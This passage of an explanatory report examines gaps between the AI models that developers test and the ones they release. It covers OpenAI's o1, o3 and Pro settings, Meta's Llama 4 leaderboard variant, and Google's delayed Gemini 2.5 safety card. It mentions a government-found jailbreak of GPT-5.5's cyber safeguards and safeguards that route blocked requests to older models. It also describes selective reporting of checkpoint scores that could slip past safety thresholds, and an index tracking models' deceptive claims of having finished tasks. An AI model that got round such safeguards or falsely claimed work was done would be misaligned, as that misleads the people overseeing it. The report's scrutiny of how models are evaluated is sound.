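He got one detail wrong. The results reported by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, were so strong that he assumed they came from the finished o1. A METR researcher replied that METR had also tested an earlier checkpoint, and that OpenAI's card said so. OpenAI had therefore disclosed at least part of the difference, but a reader could spend hours on the card and miss it.

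The American and British governments' AI safety institutes also tested o1 before launch and found a weakness much like the one Roon described. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by the US standards agency NIST, reports that their version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but the results were still mixed. o1 solved 45% of the US institute's 40 cybersecurity challenges, against 35% for the best older model, but only 50% of the UK institute's software engineering tasks, against 67%. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about any other version.

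Roon also defended the practice, arguing that models now arrive so quickly that OpenAI has to write many more cards, and that tests for dangerous abilities are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, rather than to show off what it can do. This is a looser form of Shah's argument about safety margins, and it may well be right about o1, whose cybersecurity rating was two levels below high. But testing a weaker version understates the released model's abilities. OpenAI described its results in the card as "a lower bound for potential risks", and using a weaker checkpoint lowers that bound further. To clear the released model, OpenAI needed an upper limit on how much the later training had added to its dangerous abilities.

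OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, published the following month, was clearer. It names two checkpoints, one near-final and one launched. OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint for red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses, and for two persuasion tests with human subjects. All the other results came from the launched model. OpenAI described the changes between the two as small additions late in training and judged that the earlier results still supported its risk recommendations. Readers can at least tell which results to treat with more caution, but OpenAI doesn't quantify the effect of the additions in the same passage.

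### o3 before and after release

OpenAI released a stronger version of o1 than the one it had tested, but its release of o3, o1's successor, was weaker than the version it had announced.

In December 2024, about four months before releasing o3, OpenAI announced that the model had scored 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI built with funding from OpenAI. On April 18, 2025, Epoch published its own test of the released model, which scored about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*. Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* that OpenAI attributed the lower score to tuning the released model for speed.

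There are other possible explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold or more test-time compute (computing power spent while the model works on an answer). OpenAI's results could also have come from a set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch's came from a later set of 290.

OpenAI's announcement had included two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's result matches the lower one. Epoch staff didn't know how OpenAI had obtained the higher score, which was the one that drew attention, but they were fairly sure that the public couldn't get that performance from the model.

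Neither figure is now a good guide to o3's mathematical ability, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch released a new version in June 2026, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

A second test, ARC-AGI-1, gives a cleaner comparison because the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tested both the preview and the released version of o3 on the same kind of visual reasoning puzzle. In December 2024, the preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium, it returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize counted as wrong. Solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%. At the high setting, it answered only 37 puzzles, too few for a fair score.

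OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The company had fine-tuned the released model for chat and other products and given it less computing power than the preview. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but had not trained the released model directly on that dataset. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can work out how much each change contributed to the drop.

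These were announcements about ability, not safety tests, and the error made the product look more capable than it was. That same April, critics made a related complaint about the version of Llama 4 that Meta entered on a public leaderboard. In a safety assessment, scores from a stronger related model are less worrying than scores from a weaker one, since they are more likely to lead to unnecessary caution. But the o3 case does have a safety implication, because in December 2024 OpenAI had a system that did much better on these puzzles than the one it later sold. A report that covers only the released model would omit what the stronger one could do inside the company.

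### Pro settings

For its Pro settings, OpenAI runs the same model differently, using a technique called parallel test-time compute. The system starts several lines of reasoning on the same question, then combines them or selects the best.

The effect depends on how the system chooses among its attempts. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote over 15 independent attempts raises a model's chance of being right from 60% to about 79%, but lowers it from 40% to about 21%. If the system can check each answer, as it often can with a computer program, one correct attempt is enough, as with pass@10. Attempts by the same model tend to share mistakes, so real gains are smaller. Still, a Pro setting can make a model reliable at something it otherwise does only occasionally.

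When OpenAI launched o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the o3 card for safety details because the underlying model was the same. Johnivan (2025) reported in *OpenAI Releases o3-pro, an Upgrade to Its 'Most Intelligent Model'* that o3-pro did better than earlier models on mathematics, science and coding benchmarks. At the time of the launch, Brundage objected that a "system" card should cover more than the model.

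Two months later, OpenAI explained its reasoning in more detail in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It said that the safety results for GPT-5's thinking model were "strong proxies" for the Pro setting, so it didn't repeat those tests with parallel compute. It did test Pro on biology, because parallel compute can raise some scores and the thinking model was already near the High threshold, where a small gain might have changed the decision. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

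There is a good argument for using tests of the ordinary model as a proxy for tests of Pro. Anyone with access to the ordinary model can ask it the same question many times and have it pick the best answer. An attacker could get close to Pro this way, though not match it exactly, because OpenAI hides the model's raw reasoning. Safety tests of the ordinary model therefore ought to cover this kind of use already, and a model that is safe inside an attacker's scaffold should also be safe inside OpenAI's.

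However, this argument depends on how many attempts the testers gave the ordinary model at each task. Many attempts would cover much of what Pro adds, but a single attempt may underestimate both Pro and the attacker's imitation of it. To judge whether the results are strong proxies, readers need to know the number of attempts and how the system chose among them.

#### The $6,000 mistake

In March 2026 two researchers, Parv Mahajan and Andy Wang, complained publicly about later Pro releases after accidentally testing the wrong model. During a safety evaluation of a different company's model, they had meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, on GPT-5.2 Thinking for comparison. They ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro instead, which used up $6,000 of computing credit. The scores were unexpectedly high. On questions about figures in scientific papers, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools scored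 around 78%, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with tools.

Mahajan and Wang looked for OpenAI safety results to compare with their own and found no system card for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, had no card either, since OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) was for the Thinking model. They estimated that for at least two months, from December 2025 until Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, the world's best system for some biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses was on sale with no published safety tests. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous content would protect it too. They objected to the precedent and to researchers having an outdated picture of what the best systems could do.

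Readers soon pointed out problems, and the two amended their post. They had believed they were the first to notice the missing Pro cards, but others had raised the issue over o3-pro and GPT-5. They had also treated Pro as a separate model, when it was probably the Thinking model with scaffolding around it. They kept their main recommendation, that a team of one to three people at an existing organization independently test such systems soon after release.

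Their accidental run is weak evidence of danger. Reading figures is useful to a biologist, but making a weapon takes much more, and the comparison they reported was with another company's model. They also could not know what OpenAI had tested in private. Their case about disclosure was stronger. OpenAI had explained its use of proxies in August 2025, but someone who bought GPT-5.4 Pro the following March had to assume that the same reasoning still applied and that OpenAI had checked for exceptions.

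#### What the GPT-5.5 card added

OpenAI stated a rule for exceptions seven weeks later, in the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting "could materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture". The rule is broader than the reasoning for GPT-5, which was about one domain near one threshold, but it lets OpenAI decide which tests to run.

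The card also reports scores on a test of biochemistry knowledge, where GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. GPT-5.5 gained 1.35 points over GPT-5.4 Thinking, and Pro added another 6.94, about five times as much. OpenAI had decided beforehand that a jump of 30% between models would call for further investigation. Pro's gain over GPT-5.4 Thinking was just below that threshold if it refers to a relative increase (27%), but far below it if it refers to percentage points (8.29). OpenAI compared the 1.35-point gain with the threshold, which suggests that it meant points.

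Another test measured the hands-on knowledge a person would need at each stage of creating a biological threat. GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80% once OpenAI excluded refusals, while Pro scored 81.67%. That lead could easily be chance, and it changed no decision because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology. But if OpenAI had been using the experts' score to rule out danger, the ordinary model would have passed and Pro would have failed. OpenAI reported the Pro score in a sentence under the chart but left it off the chart.

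The proxy argument looks stronger in cybersecurity, because OpenAI had already given the ordinary model many attempts, and a scaffold, whether an attacker's or OpenAI's, might not add much to that. In its capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, OpenAI scored success over 12 attempts. In its simulated networks, one success in 16 trials counted as a pass. Its most open-ended test let the model pursue many lines of investigation in parallel, for days in some runs, as it looked for flaws in widely used software.

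OpenAI didn't run the capture-the-flag exercises on Pro because the ordinary model had already reached the top of the scale. That is a fair reason, since the exercises could no longer have shown an improvement. OpenAI did run Pro on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, and measured success on a single attempt. Both versions did slightly better than earlier models.

### Same weights, different safeguards

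Safeguards can also change between the test and the launch. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. Expert testers took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify whether the final set-up worked because OpenAI had given it a misconfigured version. OpenAI says the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from a separate series of outside tests.

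Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, show the distinction between a model and a system. They share the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, but have different safeguards. The same is true of the later 5.1 pair. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, an older model can answer instead.

A score for Fable 5 can therefore combine the results of two models. Suppose the shared weights could solve 80% of a set of cybersecurity tasks and the older model could solve 40%. If the safeguards sent half of the tasks to the older model, and the two halves were equally hard, Fable 5 would score 60%, which neither model would score alone. Changing the safeguards could move the score to 50% or 70% without changing the weights.

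An outside tester with only public access must decide how to treat the older model's answers. Scoring them like any other answers fairly represents what an ordinary customer gets. Leaving those tasks out measures the newer model alone, but only on requests that the safeguards let through, which are probably the less dangerous ones. Counting the older model's answers as failures makes the newer model look weaker than it is.

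Mythos 5 is the better choice for a tester who wants to know what the weights can do, but using it requires Anthropic's approval. The tester would then learn little about the risk from an ordinary customer, and more about the risk if someone bypassed Fable's safeguards or stole the weights. Both risks are reasonable to measure, but a score reported under the name "Fable 5" is hard to interpret if the report doesn't specify which one the tester chose, or how many answers came from the older model.

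### How far results move between versions

Developers and critics both accept that tested and released versions differ. They disagree about whether the differences are large enough to change a safety decision, which developers could measure. The published comparisons vary widely.

| Test | Lower score | Higher score | Known or possible differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Released o3, medium setting: 53% | o3 preview, limited compute: 76% | Model, training data, computing power |
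| FrontierMath | Released o3, tested by Epoch: about 10% | o3 as announced: 25% | Model, computing power, scaffold, problems |
| Biochemistry knowledge | GPT-5.5: 32.3% | GPT-5.5 Pro: 39.3% | Parallel compute |
| Expert-level cybersecurity tasks | GPT-5.5, one attempt: 66.7% | GPT-5.5, up to five attempts: 90.5% | Number of attempts |

The cybersecurity figures are from the UK institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and show how much extra attempts can affect results even when the weights are identical. The o3 figures show that two models with the same name can score more than 20 points apart, but OpenAI had changed so much between them that the gap is weak evidence of how much an ordinary month of final training changes scores.

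None of these pairs compares a near-final checkpoint with the model released shortly afterwards, which is the comparison at issue in the o1 dispute. A developer could make that comparison by running the same automated tests on both and publishing both scores. After ten or twenty releases, readers would know the typical gain and the largest so far. If the largest were three points, Shah's 25-point margin would be more than enough, and testing an earlier checkpoint would be a sensible way to save time. If gains of 15 points sometimes occurred, a developer whose model was ten points below a threshold would have to test the final version. It couldn't rely on the average gain, because a developer that uses proxies to rule out danger has to allow for unusual cases.

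The tests would need to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If two equally good versions of a model each answer a different set of 100 questions and get about half of them right, their scores will differ by more than 14 percentage points about one time in 20. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces this noise, and running each question several times reduces it further.

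Developers would also have to hold everything else constant, which is harder than it sounds. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it published scores for competing models alongside its own. Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the page and found that the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had dropped from 87.8% to 78% in about three hours, and was 83% the next day. Anthropic's model presumably hadn't changed. OpenAI told the magazine that it always verifies results before publication and that adjustments between draft and final versions are normal. But if a reader had seen only the first two scores, labeled as two different checkpoints, they might have concluded that the model had become about ten points worse.

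At least one outside tester plans to compare the tested and released models. SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in early April 2026 with its biological content filters switched off. The later checkpoint exceeded all the human expert scores on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. Both checkpoints differed slightly from the model that OpenAI released two weeks later. According to OpenAI, SecureBio intends to repeat its tests on the released model and report any differences "as needed", though a report of no differences would be just as useful for this comparison.

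## Meta's Llama 4 leaderboard entry

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and advertised its rating on a public leaderboard, which ranked models by users' votes and was not a safety test. The rating belonged to a different version of Maverick from the one people could download. Within a week, outsiders could compare the two versions.

### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

The rating came from LMArena, a website that researchers launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and that is now called Arena. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models to answer it, labeled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes for one answer, calls it a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't sway the visitor.

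If LMArena simply counted wins, a model that happened to face weak opponents would look too good. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from the results of many pairwise contests. If *d* is the rating of model A minus the rating of model B, the chance that A wins a vote is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A gap of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, as *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) explains. Smaller gaps mean much less:

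| Rating gap | Higher-rated model's chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 20 points | 53% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

The ratings measure only the gaps between models, so a rating of 1417 has no meaning by itself. People often call these ratings "Elo" scores, after the chess rating system the site first used.

Visitors choose what to ask and vote for the answer they like better. Many of them are software developers, and one published sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

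### The two Mavericks

In its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta credited the rating of 1417 to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That rating put the model second on the leaderboard, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The result mattered commercially because Meta was giving away Maverick's weights, and a free model near the top would have been a serious rival to the paid ones.

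Researchers reading Meta's documentation then noticed that the second-place model, an experimental version, wasn't the one Meta had released to the public. Meta had described the experimental version in its materials as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), which credited TechCrunch with the first report. Other testers had been getting worse results from the public version than the ranking led them to expect.

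Meta had disclosed the difference in the same sentence as the rating. But that sentence began as a claim about Llama 4 Maverick's value for money, and Meta didn't add that developers couldn't download the experimental version. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, told The Verge that the second-place ranking had impressed him and that he was annoyed with himself for not reading the small print. He now considered the score worthless, because "I can't even use the model that they got a high score on".

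LMArena responded two days after the release. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it said that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have stated plainly that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and promised to test the public version and update its rules. The Verge judged that Meta hadn't explicitly broken the existing rules. Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena".

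The published contests gave some idea of what the customizing had done. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The model fell from second place to fifth under LMArena's style control setting, which adjusts the ratings for features such as length and formatting.

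By April 12, LMArena had ranked the public version of Maverick 32nd. The Decoder cautioned that neighboring models' scores often differed only slightly, and that the same table placed an older model, Qwen 2.5, above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ranking therefore doesn't prove that Maverick was a poor model, but it does show that voters rated the public version far below the experimental one. Length and formatting apparently don't explain the whole gap, since adjusting for them had lowered the experimental version by only three places.

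### Did Meta train on the tests?

At the same time, a more serious rumor spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions and answers of standard benchmarks. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied it, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He said the results were uneven because the companies and websites running the new models hadn't yet set them up properly.

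Some evidence supports the idea that early tests scored the models unfairly. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had been marking multiple-choice answers wrong if the model phrased them as "The best answer is A". When it began to accept that wording, the smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's index, although Maverick rose only from 49 to 50. But faulty set-ups can't account for the LMArena result, because Meta had acknowledged entering a different version.

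The best-known later account comes from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who spoke to the Financial Times in January 2026 as he left to start his own company. According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, he said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". This goes further than Meta's statements in April 2025, which concerned a single leaderboard. LeCun wasn't a neutral witness, since he was also criticizing Meta's AI operation more widely at the time, as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported. But his account fits what was already known about the LMArena entry. It also doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, because a company can choose the version that scores best on each benchmark without having trained any version on the answers.

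The episode still affected Meta's reputation a year later, when the company launched its next major model in April 2026. Kahn (2026) wrote in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta had manipulated Llama 4's results. He added that Meta later admitted using specialized, unreleased versions of the model, though he didn't specify who made the admission. He judged that Muse Spark made Meta competitive again only if independent experts could confirm its published scores.

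### Twenty-seven private variants

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that the experimental Maverick was probably one of many models Meta had tested on LMArena, which lets developers test unreleased models under code names. The researchers collected about 5,800 random contests from the site between January and March and asked each anonymous model who had made it. If a model consistently named one company, they attributed it to that company.

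By this method they counted 27 private Meta models in March alone, just before the Llama 4 launch, and another 16 on LMArena's separate leaderboard for images. Over the three months, Google had ten on the main leaderboard and academic laboratories had none. The method is approximate because a model's answers about its origin may be inconsistent or wrong. The period also coincided with Meta's launch, and other companies may test as heavily before theirs. In its reply, LMArena disputed several of the paper's claims but not the count of 27.

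Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose own models compete on LMArena. They disclosed this and explained how the study began. They had noticed that voters saw one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. They complained to LMArena in November 2024 and learned in the discussions that followed that some companies were testing several variants in private.

The researchers objected mainly that, after private tests, a developer could look at all the ratings, publish the best one and withdraw the rest. They argued that this breaks the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that a rating is an unbiased sample of how well a model does. Private testing also gives developers data, because they see the prompts that visitors send to their models. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

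The team trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data to test how much LMArena data helps. On a set of 500 prompts from the site, the copy with no LMArena data won 23.5% of contests against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and the copy with 70% LMArena data won 49.9%. The 70% copy scored slightly lower than the copy with none on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. LMArena objected that the 500 prompts are a fixed test with an AI judge and no human voters. That is a fair limit on the result, but it's still reasonable evidence that a developer can make a model much better at what LMArena rewards without making it more knowledgeable.

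### What picking the best result is worth

If a developer enters ten equally good variants, their ratings will still differ because different visitors vote on different prompts. If the random errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 1.5 standard errors too high. For the highest of 27, the figure is about 2.0.

Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering the same Cohere model twice under different code names, without telling LMArena. The two entries got ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 10 points, and the highest of 27 such ratings would be about 20 points too high on average.

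| Equally good variants | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess if the error is 10 points | Excess if the error is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argued that the two ratings were within each other's margins of error and so were not evidence of a real difference. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because the two models were identical and a developer allowed to publish only the higher rating would have gained 17 points and passed four competitors by chance.

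LMArena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which is hard to reconcile. LMArena replied that the simulated gain depended entirely on how widely the researchers chose to spread the variants' ratings. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes. This matches the last row of the table if the standard error is 5 points, which is plausible because errors shrink as votes accumulate. Ten variants would yield 100 points only if their ratings had a standard deviation of about 65, far more than chance would produce with that many votes.

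Much of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. Singh and colleagues tested this too, with two versions of a larger Cohere model that had done about equally well on internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059 on LMArena, with nine models in between, though some of that gap may also be luck.

LMArena sees no problem with gains of this kind. It argued that both the company and the public benefit when a company uses the site to find its best model. This is a good argument when the company releases the variant that won, but Meta released a different model from the one that earned the high rating, and voters liked it much less.

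Customization probably accounts for most of the fall from second place to 32nd. Luck worth 10 or 20 points might lift a model by a few places in a crowded table, but is unlikely to lift it by 30.

LMArena also pointed out that the effect of luck on a rating shrinks after a model's release, because visitors keep voting and their votes don't share the chance error in the earlier ones. A 20-point excess should fall to about 10 points once there are as many new votes as old ones, and to about 5 once there are three times as many. But Meta quoted its rating on launch day, when publicity is greatest and there are no new votes yet.

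### How the rules changed

The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was an "unstated policy", as Singh and colleagues called it. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had already disclosed private testing in rules published on March 1, 2024, which included a section on unreleased models. But LMArena promised in its reply to "explicitly state" in future that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that this had not been clear before.

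In new rules dated May 27, LMArena (2025) said it would mark a model's score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before the release. The label would stay until the score had received 2,000 new votes. From July 2025, LMArena would also publish all the votes behind the leaderboard so that others could recalculate it.

These changes dealt with lucky scores better than with substituted models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that the site had done more to address substitution by April 30, 2026. A developer that wants a leaderboard rating before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena now treats any score that includes pre-release votes as preliminary, however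 many variants the developer tried.

The same model weights can behave differently under different instructions. Arena's April 2026 rules still let a developer choose the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer include the sentence that allowed this.

Arena has not adopted the main remedies that Singh and colleagues proposed, which were to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private variants at a time, such as three. Arena still allows multiple variants, subject to capacity, and still lets a developer withdraw one during testing. It reports the private results only to the developer. The leaderboard now shows when a score is preliminary, but not how many variants the developer chose it from.

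### From preference to safety

Maverick's Arena ranking doesn't measure its safety, because a voter who prefers a friendly, well-formatted answer isn't checking whether the model would help make a weapon. In October 2026, Arena added a separate Alignment Index for reliability, which its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes as tracking unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims of having finished a task.

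Meta published little evidence about Llama 4's safety at the time. Critics faulted the model card for its length and lack of detail. The only test results in the announcement's section on safeguards were about political bias, such as a fall in refusals on debated topics from 7% to below 2%.

Selection can also distort safety tests, where a developer benefits from a low score instead of a high one. Suppose ten checkpoints would each score 65% on a test of dangerous knowledge if it had no random error, but each measured score has an independent error of 5 percentage points. The lowest of the ten scores would average about 57%. A developer with a threshold of 60% could clear the model by reporting only that score, without stating anything false. Nothing in the Llama 4 dispute suggests that Meta did this, but readers can rule out such selection only if a system card discloses how many versions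 took the test, how the developer chose which result to publish, and which version produced it.

Mistakes of this kind would be harder to catch in a safety report, since outsiders can rarely repeat the tests. LMArena could rank the public version of Maverick within days because Meta had released the weights and the site tests every model the same way.

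## When is a safety report late or missing?

People can't argue about which version a developer tested until the developer publishes a report. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published no safety report for more than three weeks. Critics said Google had broken a promise, which Google denied. Google's promises set no deadline and didn't specify whether a trial version counts as a release, so they couldn't settle the dispute.

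### From launch to full report

On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was on its way. According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), published the next day, Google considered the model an "experimental" release and planned to publish its card later. The card still hadn't appeared when Nolan and Kahn wrote about it on April 9. Google also hadn't answered their question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had let the British institute test earlier Gemini models.

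Google published a six-page card on April 17, as Bazmi (2025) reported in *Google's AI safety promises under scrutiny after Gemini report*. This was 23 days after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same day, Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Google called any suggestion that it had broken a commitment "inaccurate". The company promised a more detailed technical report once it had made a final version of the model fully available.

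By May 9, 45 days after the release, Google DeepMind had expanded its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to include results from tests for dangerous abilities in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and deception. The longer technical report followed in late June, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. The company's index, *Model cards*, lists the 2.5 Pro card as last updated on June 27, 94 days after the release.

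Nolan was wrong to write that the longer report came months after the full version of the model. On May 9 Google was still calling the model a preview and had not made it generally available, so the gap was less than two months. Measured from March 25, though, the delay was three weeks, six weeks or three months, depending on how much a document must contain to count as the report.

### What the six pages left out

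Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the April card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project were also disappointed by how little it contained. Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that they noted it didn't mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Without that information, outsiders could hardly assess the model's risks.

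The May 9 version met this objection by adding a section on the framework. The section showed that leaving the framework out of the April card had mattered, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached an alert threshold in cybersecurity, which Google sets well below the level it considers critical. Google DeepMind wrote that its models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future", and that it would test more often and speed up its work on safeguards. By then, people had been using the model without this information for between 23 and 45 days.

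The delay probably did little harm in this case. The model stayed below every critical level, and on Google's more comprehensive set of cybersecurity exercises it solved 21 of 48, including four of the 12 hard ones. But a company that depended on Gemini, or had to defend its network against people using Gemini, would have had good reason to want the warning in March.

### Had Google finished its tests?

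Bankston suspected that the card was late and thin because Google "hadn't finished its safety testing before releasing its most powerful model". He thought Google might still not have finished by April 17. He also suggested that Google might instead have adopted a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all its users.

Google's statement of April 2 would be true even if Google had run its tests for dangerous abilities after the launch, although it seems to rule out unfinished testing. The spokesperson said that Google had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. According to the May card, the model's developers run development evaluations during and after training. A separate team runs assurance evaluations, largely to check whether the model breaks content rules, such as those on child safety and hate speech. Google describes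 the tests for dangerous abilities under a different heading, as something it does "in addition".

The card doesn't give the dates of the tests. In it, Google explains that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This is the safety-margin argument that Rohin Shah later defended, and it suggests that Google may have been willing to launch based on the older model's results. If so, the argument held up, though the new model came close enough to the critical level in cybersecurity to trigger an alert. Including the test dates in the card would have answered Bankston's question.

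### The lawmakers' letter

The dispute resumed in August 2025, when 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also complained that the "minimal" card lacked substantive detail about external testing, and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part.

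The May card supports them on outside testing. Google wrote that external testers had also examined the model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it did not name the testers in that passage and reported only its own results.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. This answered a question Fortune had asked in April. But in the statement as Nolan quoted it, Google didn't specify when they had tested the model. The timing matters because a test after launch can lead to repairs but can't delay the release or change the safeguards it launched with. The lawmakers had asked Google to publish, for every release, the exact timing of such tests and the testers' names.

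The lawmakers also asked Google to commit to a set timetable for its reports and to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model. That definition is central to the disagreement. By August, Google had published a long report on Gemini 2.5, so it could fairly say that it had reported on the model's abilities and limitations, as it had promised in Seoul. The lawmakers' charge holds only if the report was due at launch and the launch was on March 25.

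### Does a preview start the clock?

Google treated the March release as a stage of development, which has some merit because models change quickly during a trial. Google replaced the March version on May 6, six weeks later, so a long report on it would soon have described a model that few people were using. Companies also learn from trials, and requiring a complete report before anyone outside the company could try a model might lead to fewer trials and more surprises at the full launch.

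But Google's trial was open to the public. Anyone could use the model, with some limits, through Google AI Studio (a website for developers) and other products, and Google was also offering it widely to US college students. Someone planning a cyberattack gets the same help from the model whether Google calls it experimental or finished. The White House commitments also refer to "new significant model public releases" and make no exception for previews.

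Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, compared Google's launch to putting a car or a plane on the market and looking into its safety later. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, since a missing report doesn't show that the company skipped safety tests. But it does fit the position of users, who couldn't tell whether Google had run them.

Google's labels are also a poor basis for a deadline because the company can change them. Google DeepMind first called the March version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in the card. When the May version came out, the company labeled it "Preview" and renamed the March version "Experimental". If reports were due for previews but not for experiments, the March version would have needed a report in April but not in May.

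An experimental model may also never get a full release. Google's index has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and a footnote explains that the company released it "as an experimental model only", so Google's rule never required a card. Google did publish some of its dangerous-capability results for 2.0 Pro, but as a comparison in its successor's card.

An exemption makes sense for a trial with a few hundred vetted testers, where the developer knows who they are and can cut off access, but much less sense for a trial that anyone can join. The lawmakers' definition is about right, and developers could meet it without publishing a full technical report on the first day. They could publish a short card with the main results for dangerous abilities when the public gets access, and add the rest later. Google came close to this in May, when it updated its card three days after releasing the new version.

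### One report per model family

Google's other rule was to publish one detailed technical report per model family. The main question is how much two models can differ before a report on one stops being informative about the other.

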